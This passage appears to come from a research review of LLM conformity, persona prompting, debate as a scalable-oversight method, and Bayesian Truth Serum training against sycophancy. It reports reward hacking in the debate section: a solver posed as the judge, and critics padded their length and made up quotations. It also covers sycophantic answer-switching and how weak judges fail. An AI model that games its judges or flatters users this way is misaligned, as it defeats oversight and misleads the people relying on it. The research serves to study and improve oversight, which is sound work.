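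In the mixed groups, discussion may have helped mainly by moving the weaker models toward the best one. In all three tasks, the best model's independent answers were more accurate than the group's consensus. Gemini was best on the jars and the football, and Claude on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which model to trust, which is a good reason to use a mixed group. An average with weights learned from earlier questions, like Douven's, would be harder for discussion to beat than a plain average.

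These gains are compatible with the evidence of harmful conformity in group discussion. A group can agree too readily and still end up more accurate than its average member if it settles on the better answers often enough.

### Expert personas

Users who want several viewpoints from one model often ask it to answer as a series of experts. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and found that their answers varied more across personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". This variation makes the average answer more accurate only if the personas make different errors and their answers remain reasonably accurate.

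In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on four families of models, using 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve performance over using none, and the effect of any particular role was largely random. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. But irrelevant details, such as a persona's name or a colour, frequently made answers worse, even in the largest models.

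The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas on six models. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. For example, one model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a mathematician persona. But personas helped models write and extract information from text, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

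Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens habits of style and caution that models acquire in later training, but interferes with recalling facts. Models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model improved on reasoning, coding and science tasks when given a persona, but the choice of persona made little difference. The extra text in the prompt may have helped them more than the expertise it described.

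Ratings of answer quality can hide such losses. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles consistently made answers look more expert, but raised their average score only in some fields. The score rose from 4.394 to 4.457 in medicine, while answers without a role scored best in finance, law, science and technology. Neither result measures whether the answers were correct.

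Personas might still be useful for criticising an answer rather than producing one. In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one agent writes an answer, others review it separately, and another weighs the reviews and can send the answer back for revision. They then gave the reviewers contrasting personas, such as conservative and aggressive. The table shows accuracy averaged across the five models they tested.

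| Questions | Reviewers without personas | Reviewers with personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| MMLU (exams) | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.1% | 84.4% |

Personas lowered accuracy in all five models on GPQA and GSM8K, and raised it in three of the five on MMLU. The researchers give two explanations. Random sampling already made the reviews vary, so the personas added little variety. Aggressive reviewers also found fault with correct answers, which led to needless changes.

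### Conflicting viewpoints inside reasoning

The main evidence that simulated viewpoints improve accuracy comes from models that reason at length before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that such models reason well partly because their reasoning resembles a conversation between people who disagree. They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems and used another model to count conversational behaviours, such as asking and answering a question or changing perspective. After adjusting for length, the share of reasoning texts with a change of perspective was 21 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training.

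To test whether such behaviours improve accuracy, the researchers altered the activations of a smaller reasoning model. With a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, they found one that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the reasoning contained more questions, changes of perspective and conflicts. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

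However, this feature may not represent a second viewpoint. Strengthening it also made the model check its results more often and abandon failed attempts. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a non-conversational one, so most of the gain was specific to surprise. The definition of conflict is also broad. It includes remarks like "Wait, that can't be right", which a single person might make while correcting a mistake.

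Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model develops these behaviours when training doesn't directly reward them. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Correct answers to Countdown puzzles made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them. Reconciliation of competing views hardly increased.

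In a further experiment, one version of Qwen-2.5-3B was trained before reinforcement learning on dialogues between several characters solving problems, and another on single-voice solutions to the same problems. All the dialogues and solutions had correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version was right about 38% of the time and the single-voice version 28%. In Llama-3.2-3B the gap grew, reaching 40% against 18% at step 150. In Qwen, a version without the earlier training eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

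This is better evidence than the counts of conversational behaviour, because the researchers controlled what the models learned from. But dialogues contain more doubts and corrections than a polished solution does. Training models on single-voice text with the same doubts and corrections would test whether the characters themselves add anything. The models were also small, and the training tasks were number puzzles and spotting false political headlines, neither of which involved stating what most people believe.

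### Why conflict could help and a majority harm

A conflict between viewpoints gives a model another candidate answer and a reason to check the one it has. In Countdown, the model can use arithmetic to check whether an expression reaches the target, so a wrong suggestion does little harm beyond adding the text needed to reject it. Reinforcement learning then favours the kinds of disagreement that lead to correct answers. A stated majority gives the model an answer and a count but nothing to check, and Hu and Qu found that small models give repeated assertions far too much weight.

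If this explanation is right, simulated viewpoints should help most on questions that a model can work out. If a model doesn't know a date, simulating five historians may not help it find the answer. This fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that step-by-step reasoning helped models handle peers' answers in subjects such as mathematics, but not in exam subjects that depend on recall.

An experiment could separate the effect of conflict from that of a majority by showing a model the same two arguments, one for answer A and one for answer B, in four versions:

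- One voice considers both arguments.
- Two simulated people make one argument each.
- Two simulated people make the arguments, and the prompt adds that most people would choose B.
- The prompt says only that most people would choose B, and gives no arguments.

B should be correct on half of the questions, and the set should include both problems the model can work out and facts it has to recall. If the one-voice version did as well as the two-person version, the benefit would come from the arguments rather than from simulating people. If adding the majority caused more harmful revisions without a matching rise in beneficial ones, the harm would come from the number of people holding the view, since the arguments are the same.

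Averaging needs a separate test, in which the model gives a numerical estimate from each viewpoint in a fresh conversation. The experimenter would compare the average of these estimates with the average of the same number of ordinary repeated answers. They would also report how accurate each viewpoint is alone and how strongly the errors correlate, to show whether the viewpoints lower that correlation enough to make up for any loss of accuracy.

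## Debate before a judge as a method of oversight

In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a separate judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Because the debaters don't vote, conformity between them affects the decision only if it changes what the judge reads, but the judge can also conform.

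The proposal relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If a model defends a false result with a long calculation, at least one step must be wrong, and its opponent only has to point out that step. The judge can then check that step without redoing the whole calculation. Irving and colleagues tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. The debaters revealed details that helped a judge with limited information classify the image. Irving and colleagues also drew an analogy between debate and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this analogy promising.

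The original theory assumed that an honest debater could take exponentially many steps, which is impossible for all but small problems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly with problem size. This holds even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many steps.

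Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, summarise earlier experiments in which consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. When the judges were human, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the evidence. But consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant is forced to defend falsehoods. In a fairer version, open consultancy, the model argues for its own answer.

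### What keeps the debaters apart

In the standard format, each debater must defend its assigned answer to the end, so neither can give in to the other. This rule covers only what the debaters argue, so a model could defend one answer throughout and then give the other as its own. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, models often changed their stated positions after debating.

Rewards can also keep debaters from agreeing. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The solver's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes it received, and the critic's was 1 − r, so the critic gained nothing by agreeing. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. This critic often conceded early in training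 but rarely did so by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution.

Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, for instance by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed high for longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

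If a critic always objects, the objection alone gives the judge no information, so the judge has to assess what the critic says. Critics learned to exploit this too. Without a length limit, they won almost every debate by writing more, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words. With an even weaker judge, critics made up quotations from the solution.

### Debaters who model the judge

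Working out what the judge believes can help a debater win. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), using four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept only questions on which each model gave the same answer after a rewording. Each model then read a description of a judge likely to hold the opposite view to its own, and chose a side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a judge who favoured vigilante justice.

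All four models often chose the side that suited the judge, in both debate and consultancy. When the prompt didn't describe the judge, they rarely departed from their earlier answers. The experiment comes close to testing the effect of simulating someone else's beliefs, because the models had to infer the judge's opinion from a description. But the prompt told them their goal was to convince the judge, so choosing the judge's side may have been a tactic. Carro and colleagues measured the models' own views only before the debates, so the experiment doesn't show whether those views changed.

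It also doesn't show whether the tactic works, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the character. With that judge, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the view they had stated earlier. Assigning sides stops both debaters from choosing the side the judge favours, but they can still tailor their arguments to the judge.

The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of debates and 78% of consultancies, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge's prior beliefs mattered, though one side may have had better arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length also shifted human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or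 not that side was right.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer answered a question and a critic of equal strength said whether it agreed, so the sides were not fixed. Both argued their case, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The main baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

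They scored the judges with macro-F1. For each kind of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of those verdicts that are right and recall is the share of such cases that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The table also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves, in the transcripts that the researchers reviewed.

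| Task | Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

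The gain in the third row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

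The critic's first message produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing independently did not help the judge as much as debate did, so debate's benefit did not come only from giving the judge more text to read.

A critic that is free to agree may also agree too easily. The critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers. They may have missed the errors, or the proposer's answer may have influenced them, since they saw it before taking a position. Having some critics record their own solution before seeing the proposer's would help separate these explanations.

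### Judges who already have a view

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured judges' beliefs before the debates to find out whether debate can correct false ones. The judges were 507 people and eight models, and the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 100 questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology.

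The researchers first established what each person believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and balanced the group between people who were right and people who were wrong. Each person then chose between two statements on a narrower point, such as what US policy on supersonic flight had been in the 1970s, and rated their confidence. After reading a debate over the two statements, they chose again.

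Models also answered the narrower question before and after the debate. In some runs, they relied only on their own knowledge. In others, the researchers gave them a true or false general belief through the prompt or, in open models, by also altering their activations. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by people and by models without an added belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
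|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The 16-point rise for people is less striking than it seems, because they started at 41% and random guessing between the two options the second time would have raised that to about 50%. Consultancy didn't improve human accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but that group started higher, so the two changes are not directly comparable.

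Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the models already knew the facts and had little to gain from debate. They also suspect that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and the small open models may have been too weak to assess the arguments. But the researchers did not vary this gap in ability directly, and human judges did benefit, though the gap was presumably largest for them.

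Assigning judges a false belief gave mixed results. After the debate, their accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about how models treat their own prior views.

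### Agreement as the aim

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without fixed sides. Two models answered hard exam questions separately, and the researchers kept 620 questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. The models then read each other's reasoning, listed the points in dispute, and each chose whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They had up to five turns to agree before a weaker model gave the final answer. The table shows the accuracy of that final answer, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

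| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two models arguing independently | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Seeking agreement beat debate by 13 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. Always taking the better model's first answer would have beaten every method on average, although an overseer might not know which model was better. The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude, seeking agreement led by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

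The judges had little effect on the result. GPT-4o-mini accepted the two models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the result depended almost entirely on that answer. Jiang and colleagues call a wrong consensus an agreement trap. The models agreed on at least 96% of questions in every set, so most of the wrong final answers must have been agreement traps.

Their counts of each model's decisions also show how well the models chose when to switch answers. The table gives the share of decisions in which a model switched to the other model's answer, both when its own answer was correct and when it was wrong.

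| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time, whether or not it had been right. Kimi K2 was best at keeping right answers and changing wrong ones, which helps explain why its pair gained most. Jiang and colleagues did not test a model reconsidering its answer alone, so some of these switches may have come from instability rather than the other model's arguments.

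Telling the models to be more or less agreeable hardly changed the result. On 126 science questions, the researchers told GPT-4o or Claude either to validate the other side and seek consensus, or to put truth first and disagree plainly. Under the usual instructions, the final answer was right on 85 questions. It was right on 86 when GPT-4o was told to be agreeable and 84 when it was told to resist. For Claude, the figures were 85 and 86. But the instructions also barely changed how often the models kept or gave up their answers, so the test doesn't show what a real change in agreeableness would do.

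### Consequences for oversight

An overseer should record each model's answer before the models see one another's. Jiang and colleagues' results give some direct support for this. On the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, independent arguments from GPT-4o and Claude led judges to the right answer 57 to 58% of the time, while neither debate nor disagreement resolution did better than 44%. Recording the first answers also lets the overseer see which model changed its answer and in which direction, which the final answers alone don't show. No one has tested whether showing the judge these first answers would improve its verdicts.

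It also makes sense to ask debaters for their own view before telling them anything about the judge. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, models rarely abandoned their earlier position when they knew nothing about the judge. Asking first might make verdicts more accurate, but the experiment could not test this because its questions had no right answers.

Dissent should stay visible among judges as well as debaters. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and it fell from 92.6% to 81.9% even where two of the three judges had started with a true belief about the topic. Without a consensus rule, minority judges changed their answer more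 often if they had started with the true belief than if they had started with the false one (25.8% versus 17.7%).

Seven-judge panels of different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy. The judges on these panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models. Among human judges, counting separate votes after the debate gave 62.5% accuracy, and discussion left this almost unchanged, at about 62%.

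The corresponding step in debate would be to show the judge the best case for an answer that both debaters have abandoned. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a single critique might be enough if the judge checks it. Nobody has tested whether this would have kept judges out of agreement traps.

An overseer also should not treat agreement among similar models as independent confirmation. Under Jiang and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o and Claude nearly always ended in agreement, but the final answers were right only about 57% of the time. Enlarging a panel of Claude copies from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. These results fit the evidence that models share many of their errors. But neither experiment measured how strongly the errors correlated, so an overseer can still only infer how much to discount agreement in a judged debate.

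Zhang and colleagues instead propose that a person accept a model's claim only after it has passed enough tests, each with a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. For example, someone reviewing a conference timetable with 20 requirements could pick one at random to check. If the timetable breaks any of them, the check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem, however persuasive the model is. The calculation also includes a limit on how often the person carries out a check wrongly. The method gives no guarantee for the many questions that have no test with a known chance of exposing an error.

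## Training models to state what they hold true

Here, a model is honest if it gives as its own the answer it holds true, and accurate if that answer is correct. A model that holds it true that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis is honest but inaccurate when it says so. If it denies the link only because the user seems to want a denial, it is accurate but not honest. A stubborn model keeps its answer whatever it reads, including good evidence against that answer.

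Training against conformity can accidentally make a model stubborn, because many tests measure only how often an answer changes. A model that replied "true" to every question would pass them. Researchers also can't directly observe what a model holds true, so they usually use the answer it gives without pressure as the standard.

### How rewards can teach agreement

Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, cite earlier findings that raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so the reward comes to favour agreement. For example, if raters approve 70% of answers that match their own view and 50% of answers that contradict it, regardless of whether the answers are correct, a model gets the most reward by guessing each rater's view and presenting it as its own.

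Test-time reinforcement learning, a method from 2025, also uses majority answers. A model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of 64 answers is right about 93% of the time, but if it gets the question right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 93% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model toward always being right in the first case and always being wrong in the second.

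The same thing could happen with sycophancy. If the prompt contains a user's opinion and 60% of the model's answers follow it, those answers get the reward. Mytsyk and colleagues know of no tests of how majority rewards affect sycophancy, so this is only a prediction. The majority would also be made up of the model's own answers, not other people's.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004 for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

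Let x_k be the share of the group that gives answer k. Let y_k be the geometric mean of the group's predictions for k, which for G respondents is the G-th root of their product. A respondent who gives answer k and predicts a share p_j for each answer j receives

score = log(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j)

The first term, the information score, is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is rarer. The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Prelec's general formula multiplies the prediction score by a weight. With a weight of 1, as here, the scores in a group always add up to zero.

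Suppose 40% of a group answers False to a true-or-false question, and everyone had predicted 25%. The scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40% | 25% | log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| True | 60% | 75% | log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

A majority reward would have paid only for True. The serum pays for False because more people gave that answer than anyone expected.

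This can favour the truth because people who know a little-known fact often also know that most others don't. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to agree, while the other 20% correctly say no and expect 80% to say yes. On average, the group predicts that 8% will say no, but 20% do. Under the serum, "no" gets an information score of about 1.11 and "yes" gets about −0.14.

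### When the surprising answer is wrong

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so it can reward a wrong one. Suppose 80% of a group correctly says that knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis, but everyone predicted that 90% would. The wrong answer is twice as common as predicted and scores 0.69, while the right one scores −0.12. The method favours the correct answer only if some respondents know it and realise that others don't.

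Groups of people do seem to include such respondents. *SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) asked 1,152 people to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, and most also predicted how others would rank them. The study combined the rankings with and without these predictions, then scored how well each result matched the true order, from −1 to 1. In one version, where people ranked four items at a time, using the predictions raised the score from 0.13 to 0.54.

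Groups of language models may not have an informed minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, each yes-or-no question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. In separate prompts, the models predicted what percentage of language models would say yes. The researchers then applied the Surprisingly Popular rule, which is related to the Bayesian Truth Serum and picks the answer that is more common than predicted.

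On 100 factual questions, this rule was right 60 to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 61 to 80% for a majority vote. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it was right 8 to 29% of the time, and majority voting did about as badly. When the researchers pooled the five models' answers to the exam questions, choosing the opposite of what the rule selected was right 80% of the time. The researchers write in an appendix that the rule produced large gains on the exam, but the accuracies they report contradict this. The exam is also an extreme case, because its creators kept questions that leading models had got wrong.

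### The serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the serum to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, to resist user pressure. ChatGPT drafted 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's statement that could mislead the model, and the researchers checked them. For example, a question about whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia came with the claim "I am from Erdenet and Erdenet is the capital."

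During training, the model responded to each question and its misleading statement 64 times. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers scored the 64 responses as if each came from a different person, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers did not use the correct answers.

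They then asked 100 new questions with and without the user's statement, and no longer asked for a prediction. The share of answers that changed when the statement was included fell from 23% before training to 4% after. Accuracy with the statement rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it was 97% before training and 95% after. The model had therefore not simply learned to give the same answer to every question.

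The accompanying theory gives some reason to expect this. Under assumptions that treat each response as coming from a rational respondent with its own private evidence, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that following the user earns a lower reward on average than answering honestly, if the group is large enough. Following the user can still earn more on some questions. In one of their examples, the model's honest answers match the user's opinion 90% of the time, and following the user earns 0.59 while honesty earns 0.37. If the honest answers match only 10% of the time, following the user earns −1.61 and honesty still earns 0.37. Mytsyk and colleagues don't prove that training on this reward will make a model less sycophantic. A group that always stated the opposite of what it held true would earn as much as an honest one, though training that starts from a mostly honest model is unlikely to produce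 such a group.

The experiment can't show whether the model became more honest or more accurate. Its answers without pressure were already 97% correct, so returning to them almost always meant giving the correct answer. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the reward would preserve the errors.

Some of the original errors may have come from confusion about what to judge rather than from sycophancy. In the sample responses about Mongolia, the model reasons that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and that the user is wrong, and then answers "false". Mytsyk and colleagues interpret this as following the user, but the model may have been judging the user's statement instead of the question. Training that only clarified which of the two to judge would also have reduced the number of changed answers.

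The result also did not carry over well to other models. Of four more models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, only Phi-3 clearly improved on these questions, and only when the prompt asked for a prediction. The researchers had used the correct answers to choose which saved version of Phi-3 to test. When the prompt did not ask for a prediction, the other three models changed their answers more often after training, by 1 to 3 percentage points, though one of them had changed only 10% of its answers before training.

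In longer conversations, where a user pushed back over five turns, all five models resisted for more turns after training, three of them significantly. SmolLM3's average rose from 2.8 turns to 3.6. Part of that gain came from better formatting, because unreadable answers counted as giving way, and the number of conversations containing one fell from 50 to 20 out of 200. One of the three types of conversation measured only whether the model stuck to its first answer, so a model could score well there just by being stubborn.

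### Does predicting others help?

The serum asks a model to predict other people's answers, so the improvement might seem to come from taking their perspective. Mytsyk and colleagues tested parts of the reward separately and tried related methods. The table shows percentage-point changes after training SmolLM3. "Flips" are answers that changed when the user's statement was present, and "accuracy" was measured with that statement present. In the tests for the last two columns, the prompt also asked for a prediction.

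| Reward | Flips | Accuracy | Flips, prediction requested | Accuracy, prediction requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full serum | −19.0 | +13 | −18.5 | +20 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 | −24.0 | −25 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 | −20.9 | +20 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 | −24.0 | +22 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 | +0.5 | −5 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 | −21.9 | +22 |

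Training failed without the prediction score. When the prompt asked for a prediction, the model stopped changing its answers only because it gave the same answer to nearly every question, and its accuracy fell to 49%. The information score compares answers with predictions, and nothing in this version kept the predictions accurate. If the model keeps predicting that an answer will be rare, that answer keeps looking surprisingly common. The serum therefore needs accurate predictions to score answers properly, but this doesn't mean that making predictions leads a model to answer honestly.

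The prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full reward. With only 100 test questions and one training run per reward, the difference could be chance. This result most supports the idea that modelling others helps, but Mytsyk and colleagues can't fully explain it. One of their suggestions is that the prompt discouraged agreement because it offered a reward for answers that were more common than expected. Another is that responses giving the majority answer also tend to predict the group's answers better, in which case the prediction score would indirectly reward the majority answer. That would help on these questions, which the model answered correctly 80% of the time even under pressure, but could do harm where the majority is wrong.

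Peer Truth Serum reduced flips about as much as the full serum and doesn't require predictions. It rewards a response for matching another response from the group, and the reward is larger if that answer has been rare in the past. Suppose False made up 25% of the model's earlier answers to a question and now makes up 40%. The average reward is then proportional to 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for False and 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for True. The information scores in the earlier example were the logarithms of these same ratios, but with predictions in place of past answers.

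The model therefore doesn't need to predict anyone's answers for this kind of training to work. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers makes it work, because Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which uses predictions but has no such reward, didn't help. They note that its scores were also much noisier, which could explain the failure. The reward for correct answers worked too, although it didn't depend on predictions or rarity.

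The tests before training also come close to showing whether predicting others' answers affects a model's own. When the prompt asked only for an answer, SmolLM3's accuracy was 97% without the user's statement and 80% with it. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, accuracy was 92% without the statement and 73% with it. But the differences between the two prompts could be due to chance, and a few of the extra errors were unreadable answers. In the sample responses, the model usually chose an answer before it estimated the percentage. Mytsyk and colleagues also didn't check whether answers moved toward the majority the model had predicted, so the tests don't measure conformity drift.

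Training with the serum might make a model worse at predicting people. The model is prompted to predict how people would answer, but the reward compares its prediction with its own 64 answers. If 95% of those answers are "true" and only 60% of people would say "true", a correct prediction of 60% gets a prediction score of −0.33, while 95% gets zero. The model could learn to report its own answers as public opinion, much like the false consensus effect. Mytsyk and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation but did not measure its effect.

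### Training with correct answers or for consistency

When correct answers are available, training on them takes far fewer resources. Mytsyk and colleagues compared the serum with three existing methods, all of which use correct answers. Synthetic-data training presents the model with questions that have various user opinions attached and teaches it to give the correct answer regardless of the opinion. Pinpoint tuning changes only the attention heads that contribute most to sycophancy. SMART searches for good lines of reasoning and then rewards the model for following them.

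| Method | Flips after training | Change in accuracy under pressure | Computation (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4.0% | +13 points | 9.37 |
| Synthetic data | 1.0% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3.0% | +19 points | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17.2% | 0 points | at least 1.10 |

Synthetic data gave the best results and used about one-eightieth as much computation as the serum. Pinpoint tuning did well only on the kind of prompt used in its training. When the prompt also asked for a prediction, accuracy fell by 12 points if the user's statement was included and by 15 if it wasn't. SMART may have done poorly partly because the researchers' version differed from the original.

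These methods reward accuracy directly, so they can correct a false belief that the serum would leave in place. They don't specifically reward honesty, because a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the model believes it.

Mytsyk and colleagues did not test another approach, consistency training. The model first answers a plain question, and that answer becomes the training target when the same question appears with a user's opinion or other irrelevant pressure. This directly rewards giving the same answer in both cases, and the trainer doesn't need to know the correct one. SmolLM3's plain answers were 97% correct, so they would have served almost as well as correct answers, but the method would reinforce any false belief a model already had.

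Consistency training could also target conformity drift. The model would predict what most people think, then be trained to give the answer it would have given without the prediction. But this would remove any improvements that came from considering other views, and it could make the model stubborn, just as prompts that make models resist wrong peers also make them accept fewer corrections. That risk would be lower if the training included cases where the context contains sound new evidence and the target is the corrected answer.

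### Rewarding answers that help predict others

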